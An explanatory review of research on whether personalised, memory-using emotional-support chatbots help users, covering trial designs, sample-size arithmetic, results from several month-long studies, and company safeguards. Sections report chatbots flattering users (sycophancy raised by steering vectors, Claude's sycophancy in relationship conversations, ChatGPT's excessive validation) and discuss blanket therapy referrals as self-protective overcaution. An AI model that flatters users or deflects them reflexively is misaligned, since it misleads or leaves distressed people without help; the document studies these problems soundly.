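A factorial trial varies two or more things independently, so that every combination occurs. *Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression* (Schaeuffele, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned factorial trial with 720 people, who will all get the same online programme. Half of them will read that the researchers chose the exercises for them, under headings such as "Why was this selected for me?" The other half will see "Why am I doing this?" instead. Within each half, one group will get a phone call about their expectations, one will get a supportive call and one will get no call.

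Their trial varies only the belief in personalisation, since nobody's programme is really tailored. A chatbot trial could vary both the memory and the belief:

| | Told it is personalised | Told it is a standard version |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the person's profile** | Tailoring and belief | Tailoring alone |
| **Doesn't use the profile** | Belief alone | Neither |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of tailoring, and comparing the columns gives the effect of belief. The same participants count towards both comparisons, so measuring both effects takes no more people than measuring one, provided neither effect depends much on the other.

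People would soon notice whether a chatbot remembered last week's conversations, whatever the researchers had told them, so the design better suits subtler personalisation, such as choosing between comfort and advice. It also requires deceiving people, and Schaeuffele and colleagues plan to tell participants the truth afterwards. Researchers should ask people how personal the support felt, because they can't assume the deception worked. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* found that 68 of 313 studies of digital treatments used a sham version, and none of the shams had been validated as a placebo.

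### Randomising one person many times

In a micro-randomised trial, the system makes a new random choice for each participant every time it could intervene. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, an app that encouraged people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly sent either a suggestion or nothing, then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. That gives up to 210 observations per person.

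Researchers could randomise whether a support chatbot uses its memory in each conversation, then ask about the user's mood that evening. This would show whether using memory helps in the short term, and when. It might help with a recurring worry, for example, but not with a new one. This design wouldn't show whether people are better off after three months with a chatbot that has memory. For that, researchers have to assign each person to one version at the start and keep them on it throughout. Qian and colleagues describe a trial that did both, with some features fixed at the start and others randomised daily.

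The difficulty is carryover, where one conversation still affects the user during the next. Suppose a conversation with memory raises someone's mood by 0.4 points, and 0.2 points of that last until the following conversation. Three designs would then give three different answers:

- **Alternating.** If the chatbot uses its memory every other time, the conversations without memory still have 0.2 points left over from the one before. The measured difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.
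- **Randomising each conversation.** On average, both kinds of conversation follow equally many conversations with memory, so the leftovers cancel out. The difference is 0.4.
- **Always against never.** From the second conversation on, users of the version with memory have both the new benefit and the leftover one. The difference is 0.6.

The last figure is closest to what a user wants to know when deciding whether to turn memory on permanently. Carryover can also be harmful. If reassurance improves the perfectionist's mood tonight but makes them more anxious about the next presentation, it will look like a success in a trial that measures only tonight's mood.

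A single-person trial, also called an N-of-1 trial, tests whether something helps one person. The person switches between periods with and without it, ideally in random order. According to *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, this works only if the effect appears quickly and wears off before the next measurement. Researchers often leave a gap between periods or ignore the first measurements in each one. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* cautions that ignoring early measurements requires an untestable assumption about how long the effects last. That assumption may be false for emotional support, because someone who has come to see their divorce differently won't go back to the old view after a week's gap.

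### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. With two equal groups and an outcome measured once, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

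| True effect (d) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of participants needed. The lower rows are the relevant ones because tailoring human therapy adds only about 0.1 to 0.2 to its effect. Birk and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 39 trials in which chatbots' total effect on depression and anxiety was about 0.3, so it would be surprising if personalisation alone added 0.5.

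Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks, with 30 people in each group. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, but one also used sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring. Stress fell by 14.2% with the ring data and 3.6% without, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A trial with 30 people per group has 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit. People also weren't assigned to the groups at random; they joined through different flyers, one of which offered the chance to try the ring.

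Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 with at least 90% power after correcting for testing several outcomes. They ended with about 330, which by the formula gives 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.22, so a null result from their trial doesn't rule out a benefit of 0.1.

Measuring wellbeing before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because some of the variation between people was there from the start. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²). For an effect of 0.1, that is about 800 per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit about 1,000 per group to keep 800.

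### Showing that people need different support

A personalised chatbot could do better in such a trial even if everyone needed the same support, because its memory might spare people from explaining their situation again. To show that needs differ, researchers have to find that one kind of support works better for some people than for others.

Suppose a trial randomly gives people either reassurance or questions about what went wrong, to test whether the advantage of questions over reassurance is larger for perfectionists, who make up half the sample. Estimating that advantage separately in each half doubles the variance, because each estimate uses only half the people, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as to detect an average effect of the same size. For a difference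 of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs 3,136 people instead of 784, and for 0.1 it needs 12,544.

Such a difference can exist even when the average effect is zero. If questions help perfectionists by 0.1 and set everyone else back by 0.1, an ordinary comparison of the two kinds of support will show no effect.

Finding out what works for each individual takes even more data. If questions improve one person's mood by 0.2 of its usual day-to-day variation, the formula gives 392 conversations of each kind. At one conversation a day, all 784 would take more than two years, even if each day's mood were unrelated to the next. By then, the person may want something else.

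With less data, chance can look like individual differences. In Romanova and colleagues' test, a tenth of users accounted for about half of the total effect of having the right history. But there were only about five test articles per person, and the researchers calculated that chance would concentrate the effect almost as strongly even if everyone benefited equally. The result is therefore weak evidence that personalisation matters a lot to a few people.

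### What to measure, and when

Satisfaction and mood are easy to measure straight after a conversation, but researchers need validated scales to detect a lasting benefit. These are questionnaires that earlier studies have shown to measure something consistently. Schaeuffele and colleagues will use the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions about the past two weeks, before the programme and 3, 6 and 12 weeks after people join. They will also give a shorter depression questionnaire every week. The 12-week measurement comes about six weeks after the programme ends, so it can show whether any benefit lasts.

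Qian and colleagues warn that a study can miss an effect by measuring before it has developed or after it has faded. Measuring early is especially risky when testing personalisation, because a chatbot's memory of the user starts empty and may still contain little of use when a trial of a few days ends.

Trials should also measure contact with other people, because someone could score slightly better on a wellbeing scale while losing touch with those who would support them in a crisis. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed 981 people who were asked to talk to a chatbot every day for 28 days. When the conversations were personal, people's preference for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI. People may not act on a preference, so a trial should also ask how often they saw friends and whom they turned to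 when upset.

How much people use the chatbot is a poor substitute for any of these outcomes. People may stop using it because it solved their problem or because it was useless, and they may talk to it every night because it helps or because they can no longer calm down without it. Average use also hides large differences between people. Birk and colleagues cite data from more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group spent more than 40 minutes a day.

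If personalisation affects who stays, researchers also have to follow up the people who leave. Suppose the chatbot with memory keeps unhappy users who would have given up on the version without it. Comparing only the remaining users would then make memory look harmful, even if it had no effect on anyone's wellbeing.

Researchers should measure emotional dependence separately, with questions such as whether people have tried to cut down and whether they feel distressed when they can't use the chatbot. They could also end the trial with a week in which nobody has access to it, with other help available to anyone who needs it. If people with the personalised version learned to cope better, they should still be doing well at the end of that week. If they came to depend on it, they may do worse than people who used the version without personalisation.

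## What happened when people used these systems for weeks?

People who talk to a support chatbot often say they feel better straight afterwards. Studies that follow them for weeks find much less evidence of lasting improvement. In a month-long trial with about 2,000 people, giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to their wellbeing.

### Two weeks with PAIR

Quan and colleagues tested the companion PAIR with 19 adults aged 18 to 33, who used it about four times a day for 14 days. Another five people withdrew during the study. The 19 completed 1,093 sessions, typically under three minutes long. Everyone used the same version, so there was no control group.

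After each evening session, a small language model summarised the day in up to 150 words. The summary recorded recurring worries, the user's corrections, how earlier advice had turned out, and where PAIR's estimates of the user's feelings had differed from the user's own ratings.

Before and after each conversation, participants rated how pleasant they felt (valence) and how activated they felt (arousal) from 1 to 9. The average changes depended on how they felt at the start.

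| State at the start | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm | +0.30 | +0.91 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if the companion didn't calm anxious people or lift dejected ones, because people who rate themselves unusually low or high tend to give a more typical rating the next time. As this explanation predicts, valence rose by 1.34 points in sessions that started at 4 or below and fell by 0.11 in those that started at 7 or above. It can't explain the average rise of 0.53 points across all sessions. But simply describing the event might have helped, and Quan and colleagues suggest comparing PAIR with unguided journaling.

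Participants' ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. PAIR's memory might explain the rise, but the participants were also learning to use PAIR. One participant couldn't tell whether the system had improved or "I interacted with it better". Another had got used to replies that were nearly identical.

PAIR's estimates of participants' feelings showed no reliable improvement in accuracy over time. They should have improved if the system was adapting to each person, especially because its summaries recorded its past errors. Participants' ratings of how well it understood them also showed no reliable improvement, though these were high from the start.

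### The corrections PAIR forgot

Nine of the 19 participants said PAIR forgot their corrections or that they had given up correcting it, while six said it took their feedback into account. One participant had to correct it "two or three times" before it improved. Another told PAIR that an event was three days old, but it kept treating the event as current.

The timing of the summaries may explain some of the forgetting. One participant found that PAIR had forgotten a presentation they had discussed earlier that day, and another had to repeat in full what she had told it that morning. PAIR wrote its summary only after the evening session, so it may have had no record of the morning until then. A 150-word summary also can't hold much of four conversations.

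PAIR also relied on some information for too long. One participant had mentioned a few occasional activities during the introductory interview, and PAIR kept treating them as daily habits.

Memory could be impressive when it worked. One participant had told PAIR that they always went straight home after work and felt inactive. When they later started going to a café instead, PAIR recalled the old routine and recognised the change as a good one.

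What people wanted also changed during the two weeks. One man first wanted empathy and later preferred practical suggestions. Another sometimes just wanted something to listen and found solutions overwhelming, but PAIR was designed to move conversations towards action within about ten turns. A third liked hearing "what I really wanted to hear" and later had doubts about the behaviour PAIR had approved of. These are only a few people's accounts, though ChatLab's users also wanted different things within days.

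### A trial that switched memory on and off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the study that best tests whether memory helps. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, and the AI Security Institute reported on the same people's use of AI for emotional purposes. Of these adults, 1,996 began four weeks of talking to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 91% of them finished.

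The researchers randomised three things independently:

- **Memory.** For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, and the advice they had received. From the second day, the chatbot had these summaries and instructions to use them. For the other half, it started afresh every day.
- **Topic.** Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. Within these, participants picked from 25 topics.
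- **Relationship-seeking behaviour.** This is conduct that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings or disclosing things about itself. There were five levels, from cold and formal to very warm.

To set the level of warmth, the team used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own to push its behaviour in a particular direction. If *h* is the model's list at one stage of its processing and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues with

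*h* + λ*v*

The team trained *v* on thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided a relationship. The number λ sets the strength of *v*, from −1 for the coldest version of the model to +1 for the warmest. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different style of conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model's score barely changed.

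The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more flattering, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Memory was noticeable but made little difference

Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot had a memory. Those whose chatbot had one gave it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, and those whose chatbot didn't gave it 33.0. The table shows how each of the three factors affected what they thought of the chatbot and how they were doing after a month. The first five rows are in points out of 100 and the last is in standard deviations. The middle column compares all the warmer versions with all the colder ones.

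| Outcome | Memory | Relationship-seeking | Emotional topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | no clear effect | +7.4 | no clear effect |
| Likeable | no clear effect | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no clear effect | no clear effect | −4.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Emotional health | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.06 |

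Memory also had no clear effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Its main detectable effects were that people saw their chatbot as slightly more of a friend and AI in general as slightly more conscious.

Warmth could make a chatbot seem more personalised even without memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the others. This may help explain why memory added so little. It also fits Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, where people grew closer to a chatbot at about the same rate whether or not it knew anything about them.

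### How small a benefit could the trial have missed?

The topic comparison gives a good idea of the trial's precision, because it split the participants in half just as the memory comparison did. For emotional health, its 95% interval ran from −0.11 to −0.01, which is 0.05 either side of the estimate. That implies a standard error of about 0.026 (0.05 divided by 1.96). To have an 80% chance of detection, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about

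2.8 × 0.026 = 0.07 standard deviations

If memory had improved everyone's emotional health by 0.1, the low end of what tailoring seems to add in therapy, this trial would have had about a 97% chance of detecting it, or slightly less after correcting for multiple tests. A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 over a good chatbot without memory therefore looks less likely than the therapy research suggested.

Half the participants were debating policy, though, and remembering someone's views on policy is unlikely to make them less anxious. If memory helped by 0.1 in emotional conversations and not at all in political ones, the average effect would be 0.05, which the trial would have detected only about half the time. The main analysis didn't allow the effect of memory to differ by topic, so a benefit of about 0.1 for people seeking emotional support remains possible.

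The result also applies to only one kind of memory. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, which was far behind the best models even then, and it worked from summaries. In the tests by Dey and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, models often followed outdated or uncertain preferences, and a system that handled these better might help more. The participants were members of the public who talked to the chatbot because the study asked them to, and many had little distress to relieve. Someone going through a divorce might gain more from not having to explain it again every evening.

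### Liking it less and wanting it more

In the first session, participants found the warmer, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions a month later.

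The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at about λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the most appealing level.

Relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood slightly more, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 (interval −0.05 to 0.05).

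Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbot. Each Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions, but most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot, especially by the warmer versions.

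The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at stopping had risen or fallen.

| | Sadness at stopping rose | Sadness at stopping fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation. Relationship-seeking versions made this pattern more common. For every 23 people who got one instead of a colder version, about one more person showed the pattern, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When people got a relationship-seeking version and discussed emotional topics, about one more person in every 11 showed it than when people got a colder version and discussed politics.

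The main classification depended only on whether each trend went up or down, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to put somebody in the 23.0%. That figure is therefore not a rate of addiction. The comparisons between versions are more informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

More surprisingly, people who talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. They also relied on the chatbot more and told it more about themselves, and both differences grew over the month.

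The emotional conversations seem more likely to have failed to help than to have done harm. The team also followed 1,506 people who had a single conversation and then none for a month. People who spent a month on emotional topics ended up in about the same emotional health as this group (a difference of 0.01), while those who debated politics did better. The researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence. It is still surprising that debating UK policy for a month would improve emotional health.

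### Getting the support you chose

Shi and colleagues tested a different preference, whether people want support from an AI or a person. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said which they would rather talk to about it. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or another participant for five minutes, and told them which it was.

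Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI's advantage mostly disappeared, though those who got the AI anyway were still about half a point more satisfied than those who got a human. The humans were untrained strangers, who are much weaker competition than a close friend.

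A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the participant had chosen AI, so people seem to have experienced similar replies differently. Patients in therapy trials were likewise more satisfied when they got what they preferred. But preferences can't be randomly assigned, so those who chose AI may simply have been people who enjoy talking to it.

The conversation also affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Given a choice between an AI and a human stranger, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The same effect appeared in people who had originally wanted a human.

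### A month with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues' 28-day study is less likely to reflect a passing impression than a question answered straight after a five-minute chat. Its 981 participants, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, are the same people as in the trial that OpenAI and MIT reported in 2025, so the two papers count as one source of evidence about long-term use. The trial randomised the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT, but it didn't randomise memory, so it can't show what personalisation adds.

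Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both AI and humans.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

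Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the larger shift after personal conversations is good evidence that those conversations changed what people wanted. This induced preference change isn't necessarily bad, since someone who finds AI support useful has a good reason to want it again. Most participants would still have chosen a human, and nobody checked whether they confided less in their friends afterwards.

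People whose feelings the AI validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. This is only a correlation; people already drawn to AI may have confided in it more and so received more validation.

The sample also leaves out many people who lost interest. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. Those who stayed probably liked AI more than those who left, so the shift might be smaller among people in general.

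### Did more personalised chatbots do better across trials?

Quan and colleagues cite a review of 32 trials as linking personalisation to larger benefits. The review itself, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is less clear-cut. It pooled trials with 6,089 participants and compared the effects of chatbots and similar programs that supported personalisation with those of programs that didn't. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, which is close to *d*.

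| Outcome | With personalisation | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.045 |
| General anxiety | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| General distress | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Specific anxieties, such as phobias | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Quality of life | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Stress | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Personalised programs did better on the first three outcomes. They did worse on the other three, though those differences could be due to chance. He and colleagues also examined ten other features of the trials, such as reminders and length. Testing 11 features against six outcomes gives up to 66 comparisons, and about three of them would have *p* below 0.05 even if none of the features mattered. The results for depression and general anxiety are only just below that threshold. The result for distress is stronger, but it is based on four personalised comparisons.

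A bigger problem is that no trial randomly assigned people to a personalised or a non-personalised program. Each trial compared a program with a control group, and the program's developers had decided whether to personalise it. Personalised programs may therefore have differed from the others in many other ways, including how their developers tested them.

The control groups alone could produce much of the gap. For depression, programs had an effect of about 0.48 when the control group was on a waiting list or got only information, and 0.20 when it got some other active treatment. There were 14 comparisons of the first kind and 13 of the second. Suppose that 13 of the 17 comparisons involving personalised programs had the weaker kind of control group, but only one of the ten involving other programs did. Even if personalisation did nothing, the averages would be

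(13 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.20) / 17 = 0.41

(1 × 0.48 + 9 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.23

The true split was probably less extreme, but this example shows how a difference of 0.18, compared with the reported 0.27, could appear without any benefit from personalisation. Programs that gave empathic replies also did better, and these may largely have been the same programs as the personalised ones.

The review covers research up to May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Many of its programs followed scripts, and five studies used avatars, mostly to treat people who hear voices. Its general findings are still useful. The programs reduced depression by 0.29 in the short term and 0.16 at follow-up, but had no detectable long-term effect on general anxiety or quality of life.

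Therabot is a newer generative AI chatbot built for mental health treatment. According to Quan and colleagues' overview of similar systems, its trial, published in 2025, had people use it daily for four weeks and then whenever they wanted for another four. Therabot drew on conversation history and was trained on dialogues made with experts. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show what the history added. Therabot is still an important contrast to the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because they caution that their findings may not apply to AI trained for therapy.

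### A year with a companion

In these trials, researchers told people when to talk to the AI. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented personas. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of these people again and found that 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had talked to chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and they told the chatbots more about themselves.

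Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person and with lower wellbeing. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, the loss of in-person contact accounts for only a small part of the lower wellbeing, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. Each additional unit of interaction intensity was associated with wellbeing that was 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact and 0.06 lower for other reasons. The second figure is three times the first, though it could be due to chance.

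The direction of cause is also unclear because the researchers measured contact, wellbeing and later chatbot use in the same survey. Someone who loses touch with friends may feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same pattern. Chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct link to wellbeing a year later, once the analysis accounted for later use and earlier wellbeing. Only 37% of the original group answered both surveys.

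Much of a user's relationship with a chatbot may also come from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, they saw it differently from their own companions. From the third week, the two impressions began to grow more alike, and how people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

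A companion's long history with its user may matter less to the bond than the user's expectations do. But the study followed only people who already had a companion, so it can't show whether newcomers would form the same impressions.

### Is it attachment or addiction?

Kirk and colleagues point out that growing attachment to an AI isn't worrying in itself, because in good human relationships the initial excitement fades while the bond deepens. They find the pattern with AI less reassuring because people also felt less understood as the month went on, and their wellbeing didn't improve.

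Addiction is a much stronger claim. Hwang and colleagues list signs of it from earlier research, including salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts and behaviour), tolerance (they need more of it over time) and withdrawal (they feel bad when they stop). Kirk and colleagues measured something like mild withdrawal when they asked about sadness. Their trial couldn't show tolerance, because it kept the length of conversations and the warmth of each person's chatbot roughly constant. Participants were also paid to come back, so turning up every day doesn't show that they craved it.

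The best behavioural evidence came at the end, when participants could leave immediately or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation. This suggests they felt something for the AI, but people also say goodbye to colleagues they have no lasting attachment to.

Kirk and colleagues note another difference from drugs. Higher doses of a drug usually make dependence worse, but their warmest chatbot put people off. They think the problem may be better described as displacement, where time with AI crowds out healthier activities. The trial can't test that either, because everyone in it spent a similar amount of time with a chatbot. The Character.AI study is consistent with displacement, but it can't rule out that people turn to AI because they already have fewer healthy activities.

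For this reason, emotional dependence is better defined by its consequences, as reliance on the AI for comfort that continues without benefit or displaces other sources of support. The month-long trials found warning signs of this, but they don't show how many people became dependent. They are also too small to detect severe dependence if it is rare. If one person in a thousand depended on the chatbot so much that their life suffered, Kirk and colleagues' trial would have included about two such people, too few to affect its averages.

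## What can developers and lawmakers do to protect users' wellbeing?

Severe dependence may be too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to detect, but companies can look for it among hundreds of millions of users. So far, the figures they have published mostly describe how chatbots reply to people who seem dependent, not how those people fare afterwards. The evidence for most safeguards also includes little about how users fare.

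### What companies measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer put that at 1.2 million people.

OpenAI cautions that the estimate could change a lot, because its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. If only 0.05% of users were truly attached and the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would also report 0.15%, and two thirds of the people it flagged would not be attached.

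Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of emotional attachment in about one in 1,200 and signs of dependence in about one in 2,500, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. These are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's figure is a share of users, so comparing them doesn't show which chatbot has more dependent users.

OpenAI also tests how its models reply when someone seems exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. Clinicians who compared replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o. However, in these reviews of sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other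 only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from a newer test, in which simulated users try to get bad replies from the model over a long conversation, and from a separate test of difficult cases involving under-18s. The table shows the percentage of replies that were acceptable on emotional reliance.

| Model | Simulated users | Under-18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | 98.9 | 93.7 |
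| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 96.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 96.5 | 92.7 |

OpenAI considers the newer models' scores comparable to the older one's. But small differences per reply can add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply 20% of the time at a score of 98.9, and 55% of the time at 96.1. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also chose difficult cases that don't represent ordinary use.

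Anthropic's published figures focus more on crises and flattery. In late 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. But in June 2026, it found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse at handling some of these conversations, and largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions Claude receives in its app.

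The best-documented measures at AI companion companies are restrictions. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, after legal and regulatory pressure that followed a 14-year-old user's suicide. A ban like this limits teenagers' exposure, but it doesn't show whether adult users are becoming dependent.

### Encouraging people to seek human support

OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people. In its sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is glad they enjoy the conversations but wants to add to what people give them, not replace it. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with anyone. With under-18s, it also shouldn't engage in romantic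 role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

The tests above show that the models mostly follow these policies. They don't show whether anyone phoned a friend as a result.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. In 22% of cases, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, professionals or online sources. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Telling these people to see a therapist doesn't help them, and a chatbot that keeps doing so may be withholding the only support they have.

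Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, gives another reason to avoid a blanket rule. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when it didn't help the person, it might learn to put protecting itself above helping the user. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and asks Claude to show that it cares about their other sources of support. Claude could first listen to the woman who cried at her desk after her father's death, and later ask whether she has talked to anyone who knew him.

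Users in crisis need a more dependable safeguard than a well-timed question from the chatbot. Claude's app uses a separate small model to scan conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines when it finds them, so the banner can appear even if the chatbot misjudges the moment.

### Memory that users can inspect, correct and delete

If users can read what a chatbot has stored about them, they can remove a preference that no longer holds. They have reason to check, since ChatGPT created 96% of the memories in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked. Corrections also helped Liang and colleagues' agents keep up with simulated users. But there is no good evidence yet that editing memory improves anyone's wellbeing, and a distressed person may not have the energy to do it. Editing also works only if the system keeps the corrections, which PAIR often didn't.

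Editing memories is a weak defence against flattery, because the ones that cause it can look as harmless as the note about the perfectionist's high standards. A button to regenerate an answer without memory might help more, since the user could see whether the verdict changed. Jain and colleagues made this comparison to measure sycophancy, but nobody has shown that users would benefit from making it themselves.

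Deletion can also remove information that matters for safety. Someone might tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, delete that conversation and later ask an ordinary-sounding question about medication. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes, separate from ChatGPT's general memory, about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In its tests of risks that emerged over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

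The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them. A novelist who had discussed a suicidal character might find ChatGPT unusually cautious a week later without knowing why. That may be acceptable if the notes help catch real emergencies, but they should then expire quickly.

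### Limits on what a system may personalise

A developer can let tone, length and the balance between comfort and advice vary from user to user while keeping honesty fixed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, takes this approach by letting personalisation change defaults such as style but not override firmer rules. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and kept the idea of fixed boundaries.

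In crisis response, personal information should be allowed to make a chatbot more cautious but never less. It makes sense for the chatbot to be more careful with a 15-year-old, or with someone who mentioned suicide last week, but a user who has asked for "no lectures" should still get the helpline number.

Developers can prohibit flattery, but getting a model to comply is harder. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as likely when users pushed back (18% versus 9%), which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

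Companies could check real conversations for behaviour such as excessive validation and unwavering agreement. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, applied OpenAI's own measures to one user's long exchange with ChatGPT. He concluded that more than 80% of ChatGPT's messages should have triggered a warning for such behaviour.

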